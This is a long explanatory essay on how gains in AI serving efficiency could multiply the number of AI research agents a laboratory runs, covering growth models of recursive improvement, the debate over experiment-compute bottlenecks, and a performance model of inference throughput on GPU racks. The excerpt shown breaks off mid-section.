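# Faster AI inference as a way to run more AI research workers

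## How chips become AI research work

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, while training creates or changes the model. Every chatbot answer and every step an AI agent takes requires inference, which uses time on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to make inference cheaper. They now have another reason, because their own models do a growing share of AI research and the number of models that can work at once depends on how much inference the chips can deliver.

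AI systems that do research could find ways to run AI systems with less compute. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, which could find further reductions. Whether this loop exists, and how strong it might be, is an open question.

The loop's first step has already happened. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT‑5.6 Sol to make that same model cheaper to run. Among other things, the model rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations on a chip. The kernel work cut the end-to-end cost of running the model by 20%. If that cost is all chip time, the same chips can now produce 25% more output, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can use the freed time to serve more customers, train a larger model, test more research ideas, or run more AI researchers.

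### From tokens to workers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Serving means running inference for many users or agents at once on shared chips. A serving system's throughput is the total number of tokens it produces per second for all of them, which differs from the speed any one user gets. Chips handle many requests together in a batch, so each load of the model from memory serves many requests. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that beyond a certain batch size, throughput stops rising and each extra user only slows the others down.

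An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. Software around the model sends it a request, carries out the action it returns (such as opening a file or running a test), adds the result to the text so far, and sends the next request. One task can take dozens of rounds. An agent can also launch sub-agents, which start with a fresh context and often run only briefly. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, a benchmark of serving hardware, treats bursts of sub-agents as a normal part of the load.

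An AI research worker is one running copy of a model, with its tools, working on AI research or engineering tasks. A sub-agent on such a task also counts as a worker while it runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work its researchers hand to agents into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, most of this work was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

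*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, worked as AI researchers. Each copy had eight GPUs, and together they had 104 hours to turn a small, raw language model into a useful assistant. The agents read datasets, wrote training programs, launched jobs, studied the scores and chose what to try next. They ran 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations, and raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version released by the small model's maker. Testing a single idea could take hours of GPU time, so the agents ran several experiments at once.

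How many such workers can a laboratory run? The arithmetic is short:

number of workers = chips assigned to workers × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second that one worker needs

Suppose a laboratory assigns 1,000 chips to its workers, and each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second. Each worker needs an average of 100 tokens per second, including the time it spends waiting for experiments and producing nothing, so the laboratory can run 20,000 workers. If a person or an agent then finds a better way to serve the model, and each chip produces 2,500 tokens per second, the same chips can run 25,000 workers, or 25% more.

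The laboratory could also keep its 20,000 workers and let each use 125 tokens per second. Each worker could use the extra tokens to reason for longer before it commits chips to an experiment. Evidence that longer reasoning helps is mixed. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the experimental judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, found that Claude Opus 5.0 scored higher the more tokens it used. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents build serving software and are scored on income per GPU-hour, a higher reasoning setting did not reliably produce better software. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort reached 96% of the income it earned at maximum effort, for 65% of the cost. Results correlated more with how long a run kept working than with the reasoning setting.

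The same tokens can also be used to run faster workers. A worker that writes 25% faster produces the same text in 80 minutes instead of 100. When each step of the work depends on the last, this can be worth more than extra workers, who would have to wait for the previous step. But higher throughput does not automatically make each worker faster, because of the batching trade-off, and faster writing does not shorten a training run that a worker is waiting for. In practice, gains may come as a mixture of more, faster and more capable workers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software on them) might mean 1,000 times more copies that each think four times faster and are significantly more capable.

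The last term in the arithmetic, the number of tokens a worker needs, is the least certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person would get through in eight hours at the speed of human thought gives 80 million digital workers. Dividing it instead by the tokens a model actually used on software tasks of known length gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did the same calculation for AI research tasks and got 2 million to 200 million. Both calculations count all of OpenAI's inference, including what it uses to serve customers, and both cover only work that the models can do.

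The estimated number of workers spans a factor of several hundred, so it is not much use as a headcount, but the percentage change in that number is more reliable. A 25% rise in throughput allows 25% more workers, whether the laboratory started with a thousand or a million, as long as each worker needs as many tokens as before. However, some ways of raising throughput make a model slightly worse, and a worse model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same task. The quantity that matters is therefore serving efficiency, the amount of model output *of a given quality* that a laboratory gets from an hour of chip time.

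### The labor channel and the training channel

Running more or faster AI workers is only one way that efficiency can speed up AI research. In the labor channel, a lab gets more research done because its chips can run a larger or faster AI workforce. In the training channel, it gets better models because each training run costs less or because it can afford a larger one. The two are easy to confuse, since a company pays once to train a model and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI, in an essay on this property, points out that a company with twice the chips can both run twice as many copies and train a better model.

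Chan and colleagues separate the channels using two extreme cases. In the first, every software improvement cuts the compute needed to run a model, so the number of automated researchers rises in exact proportion. In the second, every improvement cuts the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so the laboratory gets more capable researchers instead. Nobody knows how to convert that added capability into a number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, but call the assumption questionable. They also note that existing estimates of how AI progress responds to research effort measure training efficiency, even though inference efficiency maps most directly onto the size of the workforce.

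In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, and doubts that having more researchers can make up for a lack of better ones. The standard economic model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. If a model can't do some research tasks, a thousand more copies of it can't do them either, and progress will have to wait for the people who can. On this view, extra AI workers are valuable mainly for work that models can already do.

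Serving a model with fewer chips can also speed up progress through the training channel. A laboratory may move the freed chips to training. Faster inference also helps with reinforcement learning, a common kind of training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so faster inference reduces the chip time this training needs. If a company reports lower serving costs followed by faster progress, that therefore does not show that the labor channel caused the progress.

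### Other claims on the same chips

AI workers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Most research ideas need to be tested, often by training a small model or running a large one many times. The chip time this takes is called experiment compute, and it can exceed all other uses combined. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference.

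Suppose the invented laboratory has 3,000 further chips for experiments. If its workforce grows from 20,000 to 25,000, each worker's share of experiment compute falls by a fifth. The laboratory could instead keep 20,000 workers, who need only 800 chips after the improvement, and move the other 200 chips to experiments, which raises experiment compute by about 7%. The better choice depends on whether good ideas or chips to test them are scarcer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as the central issue. If careful thought can replace experiments, a growing AI workforce keeps adding to progress. Otherwise, the added workers wait for chips.

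Laboratories move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Laboratories will therefore use freed chip time, though not necessarily to run more AI workers. They could instead use it to serve customers, since OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity.

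### A one-off gain and a compounding one

A single 25% improvement takes the laboratory from 20,000 workers to 25,000. That gain lasts, but it compounds only if the 5,000 additional workers find a saving that the original 20,000 would have missed or found later. If every round of research brought another 25%, the workforce would grow to 31,250, then to about 39,000, and so on. If each round brought half the percentage gain of the round before, the workforce would level off near 31,800.

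Acceleration requires the growth rate itself to rise, so steady compounding does not qualify. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and chips. The paper contrasts this with a growth spurt, which ends when the easy part of the problem runs out. It gives kernels as an example of a problem with little room for improvement, since a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.

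To establish compounding, one has to show that the added AI workers caused the later savings. A long record of falling costs is not enough. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But those estimates date from early 2025, before agents did much of the research, and part of the fall came from better hardware.

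Most analyses of the loop, including Davidson and Houlden's, assume fixed compute, meaning that the stock of chips does not change while the software improves. This assumption separates the effect of better software from the effect of buying more chips. In practice, no leading laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, which would have allowed about four times as many workers with no improvement in software.

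### What different evidence can test

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, with flawed data and models in the work so far. Part of the difficulty is that hardly any study covers more than one or two of the loop's several links.

Economists can use growth models of the whole loop to work out what would follow if each link had a certain strength, and which unknown matters most, but the strengths themselves have to be measured. Performance models and benchmarks of serving systems provide one of these measurements, the tokens per second that a chip can deliver at a speed an agent can use. Controlled experiments such as *Singularity-Bench* test whether agents can find savings at all. These experiments are limited by their starting point, because agents that beat public serving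 software may find much less to improve in code that a laboratory's own engineers have spent years tuning.

Company reports cover that production code directly, but the companies choose what to publish, and OpenAI does not compare its 20% with what its engineers would have achieved in the same months without the model. Usage and spending records can show whether laboratories put freed chip time into AI workers, but little of this information is public. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI workers and found none.

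Measuring the last link, from more AI workers to faster research, requires statistical studies of past research or field studies inside laboratories. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four companies, and two reasonable versions of their model produced opposite results on whether labor can substitute for experiment compute.

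## Growth models of AI copies that do AI research

Economists often treat research as a production process, with researchers and equipment as inputs and ideas as the output. Whitfill and Wu adapted this approach to AI research, where some ideas can increase the number of researchers.

### The Whitfill–Wu model

The model starts with A, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, and K_inf, the chips on which the laboratory runs trained models. If its algorithms become twice as good, the laboratory gets as much work from its chips as it would from twice the chips, so A × K_inf measures its effective compute. Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. If one copy of it takes an amount c of compute to run, then

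copies = A × K_inf ÷ c

Human researchers, H, work alongside the copies, so total research labor is

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

In the model as written, all the inference chips run AI researchers. For a laboratory that also serves customers, Whitfill and Wu divide c by the share of inference compute that goes to research. If that share is a quarter, each copy is counted as using four times as much compute.

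The people and the copies share a fixed amount of experiment compute, K_res. A function F combines it with labor into a single quantity, research effort:

F = [γ × K_res^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiment compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K_res^γ × L^(1−γ).

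Research effort then improves the algorithms at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant for general productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is the parallelization penalty. With λ = 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by only about 52%. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. At φ = 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. When φ is below 1, each further percent of growth takes more effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

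Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed, including the chips and the number of people.

### Three conditions for explosive growth

By explosive growth, Whitfill and Wu mean that the growth rate of A keeps rising without limit. Whether this happens depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
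| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, neither labor nor experiment compute can fully replace the other. Even an unlimited number of workers can produce only a limited amount of research effort, because they lack the compute to test all their ideas. Growth can then explode only if discoveries make later discoveries easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would also let a fixed team of humans set off an explosion without AI.

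At σ = 1 there is no such ceiling, but limited compute still reduces the gain from adding workers. With compute fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by 2^(1−γ), which is about 1.41 if the two inputs have equal weight. Growth becomes explosive if the additional copies contribute enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements, even after scarce compute and parallel work reduce their contribution.

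If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is above 1, careful thought can eventually replace experiments. The condition then includes only the parallelization penalty, without the discount for scarce compute.

A small change in σ can reverse the result, which is why the conflicting statistical estimates of σ matter so much. For example, if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the sum is 0.8 at σ = 1 and growth slows down. For any σ above 1, the sum is 1.1 and growth explodes, even though improvements are just as hard to find.

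Whitfill and Wu also give a version of the model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. The number of such experiments is the compute for experiments, K_res, divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. In this version, better algorithms cannot relieve a shortage of these experiments, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for training by the same proportion.

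### The loop for serving efficiency alone

In this model, A covers every software gain, including new architectures, better training methods and faster kernels. Many of these gains also make each copy more capable, though the equations count only the number of copies. A serving gain is narrower because it lets the laboratory run more copies of the same trained model without making each copy more capable.

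The loop for serving alone therefore needs its own equations. The version here is an adaptation of Whitfill and Wu's model and does not come from their paper. Let S be serving efficiency, S_max the highest serving efficiency that the chips allow for a given model, and F_s the research effort that the laboratory puts into serving:

copies = S × K_inf ÷ c

dS/dt = θ × S^φ × F_s^λ × (1 − S ÷ S_max)

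The last factor is close to 1 while serving software is far from its limit and falls to 0 at the limit. This rules out an explosion, because the number of copies can't exceed S_max × K_inf ÷ c, however favorable σ, φ and λ are. The three conditions now determine only whether growth can speed up for a while before the number of copies approaches that ceiling.

Progress may stall well before S_max if agents can improve only some parts of the serving system. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case in which total compute use is the sum of what two necessary processes use, and AI can reduce only one of them. As that process uses less compute, further reductions matter less. If it takes 40% of chip time, for example, eliminating it would raise output by a factor of only 1.67, since the other 60% remains.

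Serving gains also don't expand the range of tasks that AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and AI can do a share α of them. Unlimited AI labor then raises research output to at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the humans would produce alone, where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, the cap is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do nine-tenths. Cheaper serving moves a laboratory closer to this cap, but only more capable models can raise it.

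However, research on serving suits the loop better than AI research in general in two ways. A laboratory can apply new serving software to the model it already has, while most other improvements have to wait for the next training run, which could take months. Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. Serving gains also take relatively few resources to check, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most to work that is easy to check in this way. They name inference as an example and contrast it with designing new architectures.

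### A worked example

The laboratory's workforce grew from 20,000 to 25,000 after a first serving gain. Suppose that the 5,000 additional workers produce a second gain, the workers added by that gain produce a third, and so on. Suppose also that each gain, measured in logarithms, is a fraction e of the one before. Logarithms are convenient because successive percentage gains multiply, while their logarithms add.

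The logarithm of the first gain is ln 1.25, or about 0.223. The logarithms of the gains from all rounds sum to 0.223 × (1 + e + e² + …), which equals 0.223 ÷ (1 − e) as long as e is below 1. The workforce therefore grows by a total factor of 1.25^(1/(1−e)).

| e | Total growth in workers | Final workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25× | 25,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.32× | 26,400 |
| 0.5 | 1.56× | 31,250 |
| 0.8 | 3.05× | 61,000 |
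| 1 or more | no limit in the model | no limit in the model |

With e = 0.2, the second round adds 4.6% and the third 0.9%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first round. With e = 0.5, the later rounds together add as much as the first, measured in logarithms. The earlier figure of about 31,800 workers came from halving the percentage gain instead of its logarithm. With e = 1, every round adds another 25%, and with e above 1, the gains grow from round to round.

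The number e is like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many new infections each infection causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI progress in general, which compares the gain from better AI researchers with the growing difficulty of further progress and has a threshold of 1, as in an epidemic.

"No limit" holds only until serving efficiency reaches its ceiling. Suppose the chips could run at most four times the original 20,000 workers. With e = 1, the workforce would reach that ceiling in the seventh round if the gains held up until then, but with e = 0.5 it would never get near it. The factor of four is invented, and the real one depends on how far serving software is from the hardware's limits.

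### What makes e large or small

At σ = 1, the adapted model gives a formula for e while serving is far from its ceiling:

e = a × w × q × λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Each term is one step between more workers and the next saving:

- **a** is the AI workers' share of all research labor. If they do a fifth of the work, 10% more of them means only 2% more labor.
- **w** is the weight of labor relative to experiment compute, or 1 − γ in Whitfill and Wu's notation.
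- **q** compares how the laboratory divides the added effort with how it divided effort before. If serving research used to get 10% of all effort and gets 5% of the added effort, q is 0.5.
- **λ ÷ (1 − φ)** is the percentage by which serving efficiency eventually rises if effort on serving rises by 1%. The parallelization penalty λ lowers it, and so does a low φ, because savings then get harder to find more quickly.

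If AI does all the research and serving keeps its usual share of effort, a and q both equal 1. The requirement that e exceed 1 is then the same as Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ = 1.

The discounts multiply, so e can fall quickly. With φ = 0.5, w = 0.5, no parallelization penalty and a fully automated laboratory, e is 1. A parallelization penalty of λ = 0.6 lowers e to 0.6. If people still do half of the research, it drops to 0.3. If serving also gets only half its usual share of the added effort, e is 0.15 and the total gain is 1.30×, only slightly above the original 1.25×. A laboratory that assigns all its added workers to inventing new architectures has q = 0, so the serving loop ends after one round, though this may still be the best use of the workers.

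Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to measure a × w without knowing either number. If a laboratory divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% rise in AI labor increases research effort by 1% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on inference for AI workers. With a share of 10%, 25% more AI workers would raise research effort by about 2%. The method relies on the laboratory's judgment, because the share reflects what its managers believe AI labor is worth.

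The same paper roughly calibrates the broader loop, in which software gains also make models more capable. For that loop to sustain its own acceleration, research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual rise has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched, though that figure has been increasing.

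Tadepalli estimates a quantity close to λ ÷ (1 − φ) by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. His central figure is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data don't settle whether efficiency gains would sustain themselves even with full automation. His model also requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough, and his central figure for that condition is 3.45, which leaves more margin. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

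The value of 1.07 is probably too high for the serving loop. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which amounts to setting w at 1. He also measures efficiency mainly by how much the inference compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen, and part of that fall comes from better training of small models rather than better serving.

### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's simulations, by Davidson and Houlden, start at full automation, when 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company. Each system thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the company's research labor rises 900-fold. The simulations then keep the company's chips fixed and track how much progress software alone can produce.

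In Davidson and Houlden's model, the 900-fold increase in labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 15. They set σ at 1, give labor and experiment compute equal weight, and use a parallelization penalty of 0.6. With these values, having 30 times as many workers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8 (30^0.3), while making each worker 30 times faster speeds it up by a factor of 5.5 (30^0.5). After also considering surveys of researchers and other estimates, they settle on a speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. In this model, a laboratory that can turn savings in serving into faster workers gains more than one that can only add copies.

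After the initial jump, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles. Software is measured in copies, so it doubles when the same compute can run twice as many. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of copies. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p (about 0.3) is the parallelization penalty multiplied by the weight of labor. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, but only gradually. Even at r = 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

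Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and let it fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They place those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, mostly by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how far human learning is from perfect. They call this estimate a "massive remaining uncertainty".

Sampling from these ranges, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. These figures include progress from both chips and software. Since they attribute half of past progress to each, three years of progress means six years' worth of software gains. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models barely changes the results.

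Little of this applies directly to serving. A million-fold improvement is conceivable for AI learning in general, but not for kernels. Davidson and Houlden give a more relevant estimate in an appendix, where they count only improvements in the cost of running a model. These include quantization (storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits), better caching, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They estimate that r is about 1 to 2 for these improvements and conclude that it is fairly likely to exceed 1.

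That conclusion looks too optimistic. In the main estimate, Davidson and Houlden lower r from 4 to 1.2 to account for a fixed stock of chips and for easy gains that developers will have used up before full automation. They do not make these adjustments in the appendix. Applying them in the same proportion would lower the appendix's range to about 0.3 to 0.6, below the threshold.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

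A general software gain can be split among running more copies, making them faster and making them more capable. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute could give a laboratory three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and noticeably better at its job. The improvement in ability would divide a copy's rank in its field by 20, so that the 1,000th best engineer would become the 50th best. Greenblatt also gives the improvement as about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, a measure he prefers for AI well beyond the best humans.

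Greenblatt applies the split to six tenfold gains, his median forecast for the first year after full automation. At the start, a company can run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human and about as good as the tenth best human in AI research. At the end, it can run the equivalent of 20 million, each working 200 times as fast as a human and about six standard deviations better than the best humans. He calls the exercise speculative. He bases the quality estimate partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by about one standard deviation of human scores.

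By Greenblatt's numbers, a tenfold gain in effective compute gives only 3.75 times as much raw work (3 × 1.25), because much of the gain goes into quality. A tenfold serving gain would instead give ten times as much work at the old quality. Greenblatt would not choose more copies alone, but he expects a laboratory to want more copies as well as better ones, because some work splits easily among many workers and benefits less from greater intelligence.

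Nearly all of these models treat greater ability as additional parallel copies. Tadepalli objects to this because more researchers may not make up for a lack of better ones. If they do not, data on how progress responded to more human researchers are of little use for predicting what happens when the researchers become better than any human.

Davidson and Houlden concede that converting capability gains into extra copies is speculative, and they do it only for small steps. A doubling of training efficiency makes a model slightly more capable, and they estimate how many more copies of the old model would have been equally useful. Toy machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Chaining many such steps can represent a very capable researcher without claiming that a crowd of less capable ones could replace it, but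 this assumes that the conversion rate holds far outside the measured range.

The objection applies differently to the serving loop, whose copies are literal copies and need no conversion. But the loop also lacks the improvement in quality that may matter most. Eth and Davidson observe that AI has become more economically important mainly by gaining new capabilities, and much less by doing old tasks with less compute. Results from the broader models, such as the 60% above, therefore provide very little evidence about how far serving gains alone could go.

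### Does scarce experiment compute cap progress?

The best-known argument against a software-driven explosion is that the AI workers would run short of experiment compute. Davidson examines it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where he calls it the best objection. In its precise form, which he takes from an essay by Epoch AI, the argument uses a CES function with σ below 1. Research effort then has a ceiling that no amount of labor can break. If labor and compute start with equal weight, the ceiling depends only on σ:

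| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same number held for AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow again once it neared that speed.

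Davidson thinks the ceiling is higher. He finds a maximum below 10× implausible and one below 30× doubtful, because researchers say abundant labor could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the software. Factories have few equivalent options. Estimates from manufacturing also come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Those estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.

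Davidson also argues that over longer periods, firms reorganize production around whatever they have plenty of, which pushes σ toward 1, and that fast AI workers might reorganize research within days or weeks. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Skeptics can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Davidson responds that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

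In the discussion under the essay, Greenblatt objected to the CES function itself. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labor by three or four. He argued that if σ were low, labor would by now be so scarce that more compute would be almost worthless, which is clearly false. Whitfill replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so firms would have shifted toward it even if the two were poor substitutes. He then estimated σ from those prices, and that work became his paper with Wu. Davidson accepted Greenblatt's point against the simple version but thought it weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

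AI researchers seem to hold a middle position. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about the scenario with 900 times as much research labor. They expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI workers could learn much more from each experiment. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

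Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. If so, the ceiling would matter little until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite the bottleneck.

Several of his replies do not hold for gains in serving efficiency. More efficient serving adds workers and can sometimes make them faster, but it does not make them smarter. It reduces the compute needed for experiments that run an existing model, such as testing a new set of tools for an agent, but helps much less with experiments that train a model from scratch. However, the search for serving gains may need little experiment compute, since timing a kernel takes far fewer chips than training a model.

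The ceiling also matters less when the gains are small. In Davidson's version of the formula, with equal weights and all research labor done by AI, a 25% larger workforce speeds up research by 11% if σ is 0.5 and by 12% if σ is 1. With four times the workers, the speed-up is 1.6-fold or twofold. The difference becomes very large only when the workforce grows a hundredfold, which speeds up research twofold at σ = 0.5 and tenfold at σ = 1. If serving software can improve only a few times over, the serving loop would reach its own ceiling before the value of σ made much difference.

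## Performance models and benchmarks of how many agents a chip can serve

The serving loop ends when serving efficiency reaches its ceiling, S_max. A first estimate of S_max can be made from how much arithmetic a chip can do per second and how much data it can load from memory per second, both of which are in the chip's specification. In May 2026, Epoch AI used these figures to model Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model whose weights anyone could download, running on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Epoch AI's performance model also shows what the common serving techniques save and when they stop helping.

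### Prefill and decode

Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes. In Epoch AI's basic case, a user sends 8,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000.

Inference starts with prefill, in which the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 8,000 tokens need about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. A GB200 rack, which can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 4-bit precision, takes about 0.7 milliseconds to do them. Attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Loading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but one load serves every user in the batch, so arithmetic is the bottleneck in prefill.

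Prefill also fills the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the model refer to earlier text without recomputing it.

In the second stage, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chips must reload all 500 gigabytes of weights at every step. At the rack's 576 terabytes per second, 1,000 steps take about 868 milliseconds. The chips must also load each user's KV cache at every step, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic also takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user, but it has no fixed time like the 868 milliseconds for loading weights. The bottleneck in decode is therefore memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can load data.

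### Batch size

If arithmetic and data loading overlap perfectly, the slower of the two determines how long B users wait for 1,000 tokens each:

cycle time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The first term is the time spent on arithmetic, which is 1 millisecond per user for prefill and 0.5 milliseconds per user for decode. The second is the time spent loading data, which is 869 milliseconds for the weights and 0.5 milliseconds for each user's cache. Throughput is 1,000 × B tokens divided by the cycle time. The last column repeats the calculation with twice as many bytes per weight and the same arithmetic speed.

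| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Whole rack, with twice the bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 56,000 |
| 400 | 374,000 | 935 | 206,000 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 767 | 400,000 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 333 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 667,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 users to 400 more than triples total output and slows each user by 14%, because each load of the weights serves all the users. At 869 users, the arithmetic takes as long as loading the weights. Beyond that point, adding users slows each one down without raising total output.

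These are ideal figures. Epoch AI's fuller model, which includes speculative decoding and a more careful treatment of attention, gives 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second per rack. The estimate fell to 400,000 after Epoch AI fitted the model to real measurements.

### Overlapping the two stages

The formula assumes chunked prefill, which splits new inputs into pieces and processes them while the chip generates other users' tokens (decode). Decode leaves arithmetic units idle and prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle, so overlapping them makes fuller use of the chip. If the two stages ran one after the other, the cycle would take about 869 + 1.5 × B milliseconds. Chunked prefill therefore raises throughput by a factor of 1.4 at 400 users, 1.7 at 869 and 1.3 at 2,000. The gain is largest when arithmetic and loading take equally long. It is smaller for long inputs, because attention work overlaps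 less well.

Chunked prefill doesn't make the model's answers worse, but long new inputs can delay users who are already receiving output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a case in SGLang, an open-source serving program, where some chips kept processing new input while the others waited to decode. When the developers forced rounds of decoding in between, output throughput rose by 141% and the 99th-percentile pause between tokens shrank by 97%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

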